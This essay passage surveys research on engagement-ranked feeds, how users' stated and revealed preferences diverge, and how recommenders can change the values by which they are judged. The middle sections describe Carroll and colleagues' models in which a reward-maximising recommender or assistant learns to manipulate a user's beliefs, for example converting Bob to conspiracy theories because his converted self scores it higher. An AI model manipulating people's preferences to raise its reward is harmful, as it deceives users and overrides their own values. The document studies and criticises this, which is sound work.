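Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain how users' behaviour can mislead even a company that cares only about their happiness. They compare such a company to a party host who sees a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have hoped the host would move the bowl.

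In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a considered self. If a video hooks the impulsive self, she goes straight on to the next one without thinking about leaving. If it doesn't, the considered self decides whether to stay. Four numbers describe a visit to the app:

- *v* is the average value of a video to the considered self while she is still interested.
- *W* is the value of what she could be doing instead.
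- *q* is the chance, after each video, that the considered self wants another.
- *p* is the chance that a video hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its moreishness.

At first the considered self is enjoying the visit. This stage lasts for 1/(1 − q) videos on average, and each is worth v − W to her. Then she has had enough, but she can't leave until a video fails to hook her. That takes another p/(1 − p) videos on average, and each costs her W. Adding the two stages gives

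videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, she does not open the app. The table shows some invented cases with W set to 1.

| Change to the feed | v | q | p | Videos watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| More moreish | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 2 | 2/3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
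| More moreish and more valuable | 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 3 |
| The same, taken further | 3.5 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 5 | 2 |

The second row should worry a company because engagement rises by half, from two videos to three, while the user's welfare falls by half. An A/B test that measured only visit length could not distinguish this case from the third row, where the extra video reflects real interest. The last two rows show that moreishness is not always bad. When it comes with better videos, engagement and welfare can rise together for a while before diverging.

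Suppose the company keeps raising p by making the feed more moreish without improving it. At p = 2/3 the user watches four videos on average and gains nothing. If p goes any higher, she stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that on this path the feed with the most engagement always leaves the user with a net benefit of zero. The company would see engagement climb steadily until she stopped opening the app, and its data on her visits would contain no sign that she was about to quit.

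The model still defines harm by preferences, because it measures welfare by what the considered self wants. Not everyone would accept the assumption that the considered self should take priority. A student who plans every hour of her week might be glad, looking back, that a silly video kept her from revising. The model also assumes that users can accurately estimate how much they will gain from a visit. Like any measure of harm based on a person's own preferences, it would not count a user as harmed if she had come to want to starve herself and did so.

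Users might try to solve the problem themselves by training the algorithm, but this may be a lot to ask of someone who opens an app to relax. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a user who decides rationally whether to watch but impulsively how long to watch, and studies how far ahead she must look to steer the algorithm towards her interests. In the running example, she might have to skip videos she would enjoy tonight to get a better feed next month.

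### What Twitter's users said about their feeds

Milli and colleagues audited Twitter to find out whether its engagement ranking gave people what they said they wanted. Between 11 and 27 February 2023, they recruited 806 users in the United States. For each person, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown, and the researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then went through all the tweets in random order and said what emotions each one expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also rated the slant, the hostility towards the opposing side and how the tweet made them feel about each side.

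The table shows the effect of engagement ranking compared with the chronological feed, in standard deviations, which measure how much the answers varied within the chronological feed.

| What participants reported | Effect |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anxiety expressed | +0.23 |
| Sadness expressed | +0.22 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
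| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting tweets like it: all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting tweets like it: political tweets only | −0.18 |

Among political tweets alone, expressed anger rose by 0.75 standard deviations. The last two rows show that users liked the algorithm's choices slightly better overall, but liked its political choices less than the political tweets in the plain list. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the service with the engagement ranking, so for political tweets, users' behaviour conflicted with their stated preferences.

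Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from stated preferences, keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted out of the roughly 20 they had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. The share of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. Ranking by what people say they want could therefore reinforce the views they already hold.

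That finding comes from an exploratory analysis of a very small pool of tweets, half of which the engagement ranking had picked. Twitter had far more to choose from and might have found some civil tweets from the other side that people would welcome. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile ones, they greatly reduced hostile content without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side. Their participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

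### What later work on X found

The audit predates the company, now X, bringing Grok into its ranking in 2025. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the published code relies on a model, service, list or setting that X has not released, so nobody outside the company can use the code to check whether the 2023 results still hold.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer experiment, run in the summer after the audit. Users in the United States were randomly assigned to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12. It had no significant effect on well-being or on affective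 polarisation, which is dislike of the opposing political side. The audit seemed to suggest that users were harmed by thinking worse of their opponents after each tweet, but the experiment found no significant lasting change of this kind.

Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the shift in opinions. People who had encountered conservative activists through the algorithm tended to follow their accounts, and so kept seeing their posts in the chronological feed. The accounts these users followed therefore partly reflected the recommender's influence as well as their own choices. Being on the algorithmic feed is also weak evidence of a user's preference, because it was the default. At the start, 76 per cent of participants were on it, and many of them may never have chosen it.

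### What people choose when they set the feed themselves

If behaviour is such poor evidence, a company could let users control how their feeds are ranked. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* reports two experiments from 2025 that let people rank their own X feeds by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. A language model scored each post from 0 to 6 for how strongly it expressed each value. Each value had a weight between −1 and 1, and a post's place in the feed depended on the weighted sum of its scores.

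Suppose the user sets "caring" to 1 and "reputation" to −1 and leaves the rest at zero. A post about a friend's first week on a hospital ward, rated 5 for caring and 0 for reputation, scores 5. A before-and-after picture rated 1 for caring and 4 for reputation scores −3 and moves down the feed.

In the first experiment, the researchers set the weights from a questionnaire about personal values, ranking by one value at a time. The 141 participants could tell the resulting feed from X's own in 76 per cent of trials, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. In the second, 250 people moved the sliders themselves. Those who changed one slider recognised their feed 73 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for those who changed more than one. People can therefore steer a feed by their values, but they find the result harder to recognise when they adjust several values at once.

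Forty-seven of these participants could freely adjust all 19 sliders. They mostly turned up the values they held in their own lives, though the match was moderate (average correlation 0.39). The resulting order of posts bore almost no relation to X's. Pleasure and novelty were the most prominent values in X's feed. The participants' feeds boosted posts about caring, equality, tolerance and nature more than posts about achievement, power, wealth and reputation.

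This is good evidence that engagement ranking does not show people what they would pick. Each person took part in only one session, so the study does not show whether they would be better off with their own picks or would still be using the sliders a month later. Health is also not among the 19 values, so the user in the running example would have no direct way to ask for a feed that was good for her health, and a crash diet video might rank well under "achievement".

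Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, asked 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 to explain their choices. Each participant first had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as usual. Each then divided ten coins among eight other posts according to how much they wanted similar material in an ideal feed. The coins went mainly to reliable sources, but participants had engaged with reliable and unreliable sources about equally. One participant recalled liking a conspiracy theory post and then getting many similar posts.

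In interviews, the participants each built a news feed from 15 posts for one of three invented people: a liberal activist, an undecided eighteen-year-old or a young conservative. Their feeds resembled an engagement-ranked feed less than random orderings did. Participants talked most about balance and accuracy. Eleven mentioned accuracy or trustworthy sources, and five mentioned entertainment. Their feeds were about as politically mixed as the engagement-ranked one, so the narrowing that Milli and colleagues feared did not occur.

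Four participants built something close to an engagement feed. Two did so deliberately, thinking as a company would. The other two wanted trustworthy posts but had trouble acting on that preference because they didn't know which outlets to trust.

Kim and colleagues cannot estimate how common the gap is, because they screened out the four people who showed none. They also gave participants a politically mixed set of posts and had them choose for somebody else. People may well be more high-minded about a stranger's news than about their own. One participant left out a dark story because "I don't think they need to deal with something like this", which is kind but also paternalistic.

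How a company asks users what they want also makes a difference. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people interviewed about what they wanted preferred the resulting feed to a baseline 48 per cent of the time, and the baseline 29 per cent of the time. Those who specified their preferences through a structured manual process were split almost evenly between the resulting feed and the baseline.

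People also forget to use controls. Barua and colleagues built a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that detects possible mismatches between the feed and the viewer's preferences and prompts the viewer about them during watching, for instance when someone dislikes a video after watching several similar ones. In a ten-day trial with 15 people, those who received prompts revised their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times for those who had to remember to do it themselves. Participants wanted to see 49 per cent of the videos in the prompted feeds and 20 per cent in the others. The exact figures are unreliable with so few people, but the difference in how often they revised their preferences is hard to dismiss.

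### Other people, children, compulsion and pressure

A user's preferences can't settle whether her feed harms other people. If she enjoys tweets that attack the other party, a feed built on her stated preferences will show them to her, and the people under attack have no say. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, tested the effect of such posts on 1,256 X users during the 2024 US election campaign. For a week, a browser extension pushed posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes down some people's feeds and added more of them to others'. On a scale from 0 to 100, warmth towards the opposing party rose by 2.1 degrees in the first group and fell by 2.5 in the second, each compared with people whose feeds stayed the same. Neither change to the feeds measurably affected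 engagement.

An anti-paternalist can accept limits in such cases, because protecting other people is not paternalism, but she will want evidence that somebody is worse off. A two-degree change in how warmly a reader feels toward the other party is weak evidence that any of its members were harmed, and the true effect could be close to zero. If cooler feelings were enough to justify limits, a company could bury almost any political argument. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* suggests a compromise in which users can turn a value up or down only within the range common among other users. That would stop anyone from filtering out opposing values completely, but it would also restrict people whose unusual tastes hurt nobody.

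The argument from respect is much weaker for children. A fourteen-year-old who keeps asking for diet videos may not understand how they could harm her, and most people think that adults should sometimes overrule her. Few anti-paternalists would disagree, since their principle is about adults. They would add that her independence should grow with age, and that rules made for children should not limit what adults can watch. They could also say that someone should still ask her how the videos affect her. As Meta's survey of teenagers suggests, her answer can be good evidence of harm even when her wishes don't determine what to do about it.

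Compulsive use is harder because the user may be an adult who knows what is happening. She might decide every night to stop after ten minutes and then watch for two hours. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that moreishness does not cover everything about addiction, which can also change how much a person enjoys something and how she feels without it. An anti-paternalist can support what she wants on reflection. If she sets a limit on Sunday and the app enforces it on Monday, the company is carrying out her decision. The same is true if the app lets her turn off autoplay, or block a topic in a way that takes a day to undo. But someone who watches for two hours without regret isn't a compulsive user just because a doctor thinks she could spend the time better.

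This reply works only for people who, on reflection, want to stop. A user with an eating disorder might think carefully about her goals and set every control to show her more videos that feed it. For her, the best anti-paternalist argument is that hiding the videos may drive her to worse websites and make her less willing to accept help. This is an empirical claim that a trial could show to be false. Without it, the anti-paternalist has to say that a company should keep recommending material that feeds a dangerous illness because the patient asked for it. The company would then be doing more than leaving her alone, because it would have to find many more of these videos for her.

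Finally, she may want the videos because of how other people treat her. Perhaps her coach will drop her from the team if she gains weight, or her boyfriend makes remarks at dinner. She sincerely says she wants to be thinner, and she still wants this after reflection. But it seems wrong to treat this as her freely formed judgment about what is good for her.

The anti-paternalist will reply that parents, friends and churches shape what everyone wants, so a company that discounted every preference with a social cause would have none left to respect. It would also be insulting to tell women who diet that they don't know their own minds. The coach's threat differs from ordinary influence because it takes away one of her options, and the remedy is to deal with the coach. A recommender can't do that, but it still has to choose what to show her. It could offer her a month with fewer diet videos and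 then ask whether she wants them back. If she did, the case for overriding her would be weaker, though the videos shown in their place would also have shaped her preferences.

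## When the recommender changes the values by which it is judged

Suppose the user in the running example joins the app in January, wanting to become a nurse and caring little about her weight. By December, after a year of diet videos, she has given up her nursing course, plans her days around what she eats and is glad the app showed her this way of life. She is not ill. In January she would have been horrified to learn how she would be living in December, but she now thinks that she used to be lazy. The feed harmed her by her old values but did her good by her new ones. The company can't settle whether it harmed her by asking her what she wants, because its feed helped to produce her answer.

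### Desires that a person no longer has

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines that he has worked for fifty years to save Venice and paid regularly into a fund for it. Throughout that time, he wanted to be one of the city's saviours whether or not he stayed interested. Then a new passion takes over and he loses interest. Parfit asks whether he still has a reason to pay.

Some philosophers hold that what is best for a person is whatever best fulfils their desires over their whole life. Suppose a man near the end of his life cared about Venice for fifty years and still pays to support it, though he no longer cares about it. If stronger and longer-lasting desires count for more, his past desire could outweigh anything he wants in the years he has left, so he would be worse off if he stopped paying, which is hard to believe. But if he may ignore a desire because he no longer has it,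 it is unclear why he must give weight to desires he will have later, since he doesn't have those now either.

On Feinberg's account, the user's interest in nursing disappears when she stops wanting to be a nurse. That would be right if her desire were like Parfit's example of wanting to swim when the moon rises, which may lapse if one no longer feels like swimming by then. But it may have been more like the wish to save Venice, which one can want fulfilled even if one later stops caring about it. In January she might have said that she wanted to be a nurse even if something later talked her out of it.

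Parfit also thinks it matters how a desire ends. Someone who has come to reject the ideal behind an old desire can plausibly ignore that desire, unless the change was a corruption. But people also lose desires without rejecting the ideals behind them, as Parfit did when he stopped wanting to be a poet, his strongest wish from age 7 to 24, without deciding that poetry was any less worthwhile. The user's viewing history could look the same whether she concluded that nursing isn't worth doing or stopped thinking about it because the videos filled her evenings.

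A test for whether the user's values have been corrupted would help, but she would have to apply it with the values she has at the time. Parfit discusses Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who loves risk and strong emotions but expects that in twenty years he will care about security and status. He can't treat those later values as equal to his own if he thinks they are worthless, and if he thinks they will be wiser, he has in effect already changed his mind. In January the user would likewise have called her new values a corruption, but in December she calls them an improvement.

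### A reward function that can change

Engineers often use a Markov decision process to describe a system that acts repeatedly. The process consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available, the probability that each action leads to each new state, and a reward function R that scores every step. Engineers then look for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the total score while R stays fixed.

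Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replace R with a family of reward functions, written R_θ. Here θ is the person's cognitive state, which includes anything that affects how she evaluates a step, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can now change θ as well as the outside world. The value of a policy π over H steps, by the standards of one cognitive state, is

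U_θ(π) = R_θ(step 1) + R_θ(step 2) + … + R_θ(step H)

averaged over any chance events. A situation is normatively ambiguous if no single policy has the highest U_θ for every θ the person could reach. Normative ambiguity therefore means that her possible selves disagree about what the system should do. It differs from normative indeterminacy, because one of those selves might still be right.

In their main example, an app can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a believer by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original state. He scores the two actions as follows:

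| Bob's state | App does nothing | App shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Believer | −100 | 100 |

By the user's original values, the app should never show him this material, even if he became a believer. By a believer's values, the app should always show it to him, even if he stopped believing. No policy is best by both standards, so the situation is normatively ambiguous.

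### Scoring each moment as Bob feels it

One seemingly fair method, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward, scores each step by the values Bob has at that step. His first exposure then scores −100 and each later one scores 100, while doing nothing from the start scores 10 at each step.

| Number of steps | Total if the app never shows conspiracies | Total if it always does |
|---|---|---|
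| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

From three steps onwards, the best policy is to convert him. By his original values, ten steps of conspiracy theories would total −1,000.

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error to maximise reward over time, come close to using this objective. Such systems count each click when it happens, and the click reflects the user as she is by then. The system can therefore change her values without anyone intending it. They also prove a more general result for cases where a person can move from one cognitive state to a second but cannot return. A system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the move if the long-run average reward is higher after it than without it.

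The change can also be gradual. In the model that Dean and Morgenstern study, each video a user likes pulls her tastes towards it, and the pull is stronger the more she already likes it. Suppose her liking for diet videos starts at 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the pull has strength 0.1 (both numbers are invented). If the app keeps showing her diet videos, her liking rises to 0.47 after ten videos, 0.81 after twenty and 0.96 after thirty. Maximising enjoyment is almost trivial in this model, because the app only has to find something she mildly likes and repeat it. Her enthusiasm at the end would be real, but it would be poor evidence that the app had found what suited her.

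A defender of real-time reward could accept all this and say that Bob is happier as a believer. Carroll and colleagues reply that adding up the scores assumes that Bob's different selves use the same scale. In their example, a person's original self scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and the influenced self scores them at 25 and 20. Both selves prefer inaction. But over ten steps, inaction totals 50, while influencing the person until the last step totals 185, because the influenced self gives everything a higher score. A company could therefore do well on this objective by making its users easier to please, even if those users would prefer, both before and after the change, that it didn't.

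### Scoring by the values a person starts with

A company could instead score every step by Bob's initial values. If he starts out disliking conspiracy theories, the best policy is to leave him alone. But if he already believes them when the company learns his preferences, the best policy is to keep showing them to him, and to convert him again if he stops believing. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

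If the company first surveyed the user in December and treated her answers as permanent, its feed would discourage her from becoming interested in nursing again. Surveying her again every year might not help, because if the feed has locked in her values, she may keep asking for the same feed.

A system that judges its actions by a user's initial values may still change those values. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek longs to be a poet, although the life would make him unhappy. A system that scores every step by this ambition encourages him to write. Once he becomes a poet, he dislikes it, and each step scores −10 by his new values. The system still keeps encouraging him because his original self would have approved.

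### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table shows what the app should do for Bob under each one if he starts as a non-believer. The app is assumed to plan at least three steps ahead under every objective except the myopic one.

| Objective | Values used to score each step | Best policy for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | His values at that step | Convert him |
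| Final reward | His values at the end | Convert him |
| Initial reward | His values at the start | Leave him alone |
| Natural shifts reward | The values he would have had by then without the system | Leave him alone |
| Privileged reward | One set of values that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer |
| Myopic reward | His present values, looking only one step ahead | Leave him alone |
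| Constrained real-time reward | His values at that step, provided the system does not alter how they develop | Leave him alone |
| ParetoUD | All the values he could come to have | Leave him alone |

The first six objectives can all permit unwanted influence in some situation. Final reward is the most permissive. It favors converting Bob even if there is only one step, because he will look back on that step as a believer and score it at 100. Natural shifts reward protects Bob but fails Derek. He would have kept his ambition without the system, so under this objective the system pushes him into poetry. Privileged reward has the same fault if the designer picks Derek's ambition as the correct standard, and somebody has to justify the choice of standard first.

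A recommender trained on myopic reward, which counts only the immediate response, has no incentive to change users for the sake of later reward, but it can still influence them in ways that raise reward immediately. For example, it will choose a misleading headline that gets a click now, even though the reader will trust the app less tomorrow. Training on longer-term reward would account for that lost trust, but it could also reward the system for building an addictive habit.

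It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. In 2016 YouTube chose each video by how much watch time it predicted for the whole session. Carroll and colleagues show that, under idealised conditions, repeatedly retraining such a system on data from its own latest version eventually produces the same policy as a system built to plan ahead. So an engineer could truthfully say that the software picks one video at a time, even though it might still steer the user over many videos.

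The last two objectives avoid these faults by forbidding almost everything. Constrained real-time reward rules out any policy that changes how a person's values would have developed without the system. ParetoUD, short for "Pareto-unambiguously desirable", allows influence only if the policy is at least as good as inaction by every set of values the person could reach. It then excludes any of the remaining policies if another of them is better by some of those values and no worse by the rest.

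ParetoUD works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor's present self, the future cook and the future teacher all think that either career is better than staying undecided, so an assistant may encourage either one. But the rule lets a single dissenting self veto any change. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) object that it would often recommend inaction in practice, and argue that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself.

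Inaction is also hard to define for a recommender because a feed, unlike a chatbot, has to show something. In the headline example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the inactive choice, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary. If inaction means showing a chronological feed, a user who follows a dozen diet accounts might become preoccupied with her weight even without the app's intervention. Constrained real-time reward would then forbid the app from steering her away from that preoccupation.

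### The same numbers for manipulation and education

In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. After exercising, she feels energetic and scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100.

Diana's numbers are the same as Bob's, so the two cases have the same mathematical structure. Many people would say that the app manipulates Bob and the trainer helps Diana. But any objective that uses only the structure must lead to the same policy for both, so if those judgments are right, the policy is wrong in one of the cases. Similarly, a series of anatomy lessons might bore the user for a week and then give her a lasting love of the subject. Her scores for those lessons could match her scores for a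 series of diet videos that she disliked at first and later wanted every night.

One could object that the description is incomplete and should include whatever distinguishes the cases. Carroll and colleagues accept that a designer could pick a suitable objective for each of these examples by hand. They doubt that anyone could do so for a whole social media service, which influences people's hobbies, travel plans and politics at once.

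The objection suggests looking for standards that the feed cannot change by changing a user's mind. Conspiracy theories are mostly false and exercise is mostly healthy, whatever Bob or Diana wants. A user's health is one such standard, but it is much less help in deciding whether an adult is better off devoted to nursing or to fitness.

### Awareness, consent and endorsement

Another way to separate manipulation from education is by how the influence works. A person who knows what a system is doing has some chance of resisting it. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models users who deliberately limit what they consume, and finds that this can prevent the recommender from persuading them. These users miss some content they would have enjoyed, but in some cases they are still better off than passive users.

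That theoretical result concerns people who can act on what they know. If the user understood that finishing one diet video brought her three more, she could start skipping them, but someone who watches compulsively might understand this and carry on. Awareness also isn't always necessary for influence to be acceptable, since a good teacher shapes children's tastes in ways they don't notice. Influence that would stop working once the company explained it is more worrying than influence that users merely don't notice.

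Consent looks stronger, but its strength depends on what the user agreed to. When she accepted a "personalised feed" in January, she agreed to let software pick videos, but not to new ambitions. She could give more specific instructions, like Alice in Carroll and colleagues' example, who tells an AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. The user could similarly tell the app in January to limit diet videos for a year, whatever she says later, and then ask it in June to lift the limit.

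Parfit imagines a young Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can cancel. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to cancel it. In middle age he does ask. She may feel bound to the young man she married, and regard her husband as a later self who can't release her from a promise to somebody else.

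Parfit observes that most of us think people of sound mind can always release others from a promise made to them. Addiction is different because it clouds judgment, so a friend who has promised never to give a smoker cigarettes can reasonably keep refusing. If a user who set a viewing limit can't stop watching and hates it, the app should keep the limit. If she has thought calmly about her life and changed her mind, most people would let her cancel it. The app records the same tap on "remove limit" in both cases. A waiting period of a few days would help distinguish them, but it would not identify a user whose settled judgment the feed has already changed.

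Later endorsement on its own is the weakest of the proposed tests. As Carroll and colleagues report, L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein count a nudge as legitimate if it leaves people better off by their own later judgment. Bob's conversion passes that test. Richard Pettigrew proposes that people should agree both before and after the nudge that it was beneficial. The app's influence on Bob fails this second test, and so does the feed that turned the user away from nursing. Unfortunately, Diana's trainer fails too, because she wants to be left alone while she is tired. Agreement at both times is good evidence that influence is acceptable, but requiring it would rule out much of education.

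Kanwal and Tran would combine several limits. One, inner coherence, limits conflict between a person's goals, identity, values and passing wants. The designer measures how far these favour different actions at each moment, adds up the disagreement over time and caps the total. Another, reflective endorsement, caps how dissatisfied she may be when she looks back with the values she has at the end. They would also limit how far a system may shift someone's preferences.

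By December the user has stopped caring about nursing, so she has no inner conflict left and endorses what happened. The running total of her conflict would include the months in which she was torn, but a feed that converted her in a week would score better than one that took all year. Preventing this would therefore depend mostly on the limit on how far her preferences may move, and somebody would have to choose that limit.

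Not all influence is suspect. *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that recommenders frustrate people's second-order desires (desires about what to want) because behaviour is a poor guide to them. But it also argues that recommendations can prompt users to question who they are. A user who sees forty diet videos in her feed may wonder whether she has really become this person, and may decide to change the feed.

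### Acceptable influence without a theory of the best influence

Carroll and colleagues suspect there may be no correct objective for people whose values change. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without such an objective. A teacher doesn't need a theory of personal identity to see that encouraging a shy pupil to join the debating club is fine and that making the pupil dependent on her praise is not. Similarly, societies hold elections even though theorists have proved that no voting rule has every property one would want.

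A company can act without first solving Parfit's problems. It can refuse to recommend starvation diets to children and can honour a limit that an adult has set for herself, without ranking every life she might lead. It can also drop a change to the feed if users object to it beforehand and regret it afterwards.

The comparison with teachers has limits. A teacher knows the pupil, can see when something is going wrong and has to answer to the parents. A recommender influences millions of strangers for a company that earns money from their attention, a commercial pressure Carroll and colleagues warn about. Ordinary judgment is also most reliable in clear cases. People would disagree about the user who gave up nursing for fitness and is healthy and content, but the app still has to choose what she sees next.

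### Whether real feeds change what people value

Bob changes completely after a single exposure, and real people presumably change much less. The strongest recent evidence is the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, in which switching off the algorithmic feed did not reverse its effect on political opinions. This shows that a feed can have lasting effects on attitudes, but not that it changed anyone's values, since people can change their minds about a policy after learning a fact or hearing a new argument.

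The evidence that Kanwal and Tran cite from other platforms is older. One experiment changed what 689,003 Facebook users saw in their feeds, which shifted the emotions they expressed. In another, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 US elections followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. Neither study tested whether a feed could replace one ambition with another.

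Kanwal and Tran also review psychological research that makes such a change plausible. After choosing something, people often come to value it more, especially if their preferences were already weak or uncertain. If finishing a video works like a choice, a teenager with no settled view of dieting may be easier to influence than an adult who has one. But adolescents' values change a great deal anyway. A fourteen-year-old who cares more about her looks in December than she did in January may just be growing up, so researchers would need to compare her with similar teenagers who had a different feed.

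Asking people about their preferences can also change those preferences. Kanwal and Tran point to experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment when they heard its survival rate but not when they heard the equivalent death rate. The prompts in Barua and colleagues' YouTube Shorts trial may have helped people notice what they already wanted or led them to form new wants on the spot.

In a better trial, researchers would ask people at the start which changes in themselves they would welcome and which they would regret, assign them at random to different feeds, and ask again a year later. They could then see how often each feed produced changes that people had said they would regret, and how many of those people had come to approve of the changes.

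## Turning a social concept into a number

A trial of whether feeds change people in ways they regret would need a way to measure regret. Regret, hostility and well-being are constructs, social concepts that researchers cannot observe directly and have to infer from evidence such as questionnaire answers. Operationalisation means choosing the indicators and procedures that turn a construct into a number.

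A badly chosen proxy can cause harm even when a model predicts it perfectly. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes software that picks American patients for programmes of extra care. The programmes are meant for people with the greatest needs, but many of the models rank patients by the predicted cost of their care. Care for someone who has trouble getting treatment costs less than care for an equally ill person who gets it easily. In one such model, Obermeyer and colleagues found that only 18 per cent of the selected patients were Black, and that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not similarly ill.

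### From a word to a score

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, divide measurement into four levels. The background concept is everything people mean by a word. The systematised concept is one explicit definition that specifies what observable things would count. Instruments are the questionnaires, rating guidelines, classifiers and formulas that apply the definition, and measurements are the resulting scores. They borrowed this scheme from the social sciences to write about generative AI, but say it suits other machine-learning systems too.

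To measure how much a chatbot's output demeans social groups, for instance, a team would first choose the groups and define "demean". It would then list things to look for, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease, and count how often each appears. These counts are the indicators, which the team can add up in this case. The team also has to decide who does the counting, since linguists, members of the groups and low-paid online workers may count different things.

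Suppose a team wants to know whether a feed makes users preoccupied with their weight. A doctor might take "preoccupied" to describe a symptom, a parent might mean that her daughter talks about little else, and the daughter might see it as self-discipline. The team defines preoccupation as worry about weight that interferes with ordinary life, and picks three indicators for the past week: meals skipped, times the user weighed herself, and invitations she turned down. If the team adds these up, a girl who skipped nine meals and did neither of the other things scores 9, and so does a girl who did each of the three things three times. A doctor would probably be much more worried about the first girl.

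Once the definition is written down, a dietitian or a teenager can object to it without reading any code. Wallach and colleagues consider this a major advantage of keeping definitions separate from instruments, and they complain that machine-learning researchers often build an instrument without first defining the concept. For example, two popular tests for stereotypes in language models relied on online workers who had only a loose definition, so the workers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group was a stereotype.

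*AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) proposes writing definitions in a standard format, as patterns with slots to fill in. For diet videos, one pattern might be "recommends [method] to lose [amount] in [time]", with a list of the values that count in each slot. A doctor who thought the list too lenient could point to the exact entry she would change.

According to Jacobs and Wallach, people who disagree about a definition are disagreeing about values and should do so openly, whereas people who share a definition can still disagree about how best to measure it. The distinction is useful, but seemingly technical choices about measurement can also involve value judgments. For example, adding up the three indicators implies that skipping a meal is no worse than turning down an invitation.

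### Testing a measure

A measure should at least be reliable, meaning it gives similar results when what it measures hasn't changed. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher whom a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have improved that much.

A reliable measure can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is how well a measure captures the concept it is named after. Researchers support it with several kinds of evidence, including content validity, which is whether the measure covers the whole concept and nothing else. The questionnaire about weight has no question on laxatives or punishing exercise, so it would miss some girls who are seriously unwell.

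Convergent validity is agreement with other, trusted measures of the same thing, such as an interview with a psychiatrist. This agreement is good evidence only if that trust is justified. Jacobs and Wallach point out that a reoffending risk score that treats arrests as crimes will agree with other scores that do the same, even though police arrest some innocent people and miss some guilty ones.

A measure should also not track things it isn't meant to measure, a property called discriminant validity. Engagement does poorly on this as a measure of what people value, because it partly reflects where the platform puts a post. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's feed of popular posts, with the same posts in different positions. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place cut the odds that someone would choose it by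 about 40 per cent. It made no significant difference to how relevant, trustworthy or well made people thought the post was, and few mentioned position as a reason for their choices.

A measure has predictive validity if it predicts something related that it doesn't already include. If the questionnaire works, girls with high scores should be more likely to need treatment for an eating disorder in the following year. Engineers routinely check that a classifier can predict human labels on new examples, but that is a different test, because the labels may be poor.

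Some traditions also judge a measure by the consequences of using it. An app that asked a teenager every week how often she weighed herself might encourage her to weigh herself more often. Wallach and colleagues warn that a company that suppresses demeaning text might also suppress what members of the demeaned groups write about their own lives.

None of these tests gives a simple pass or fail, and a measure that works for adults in a survey may not work for fourteen-year-olds in a clinic.

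### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

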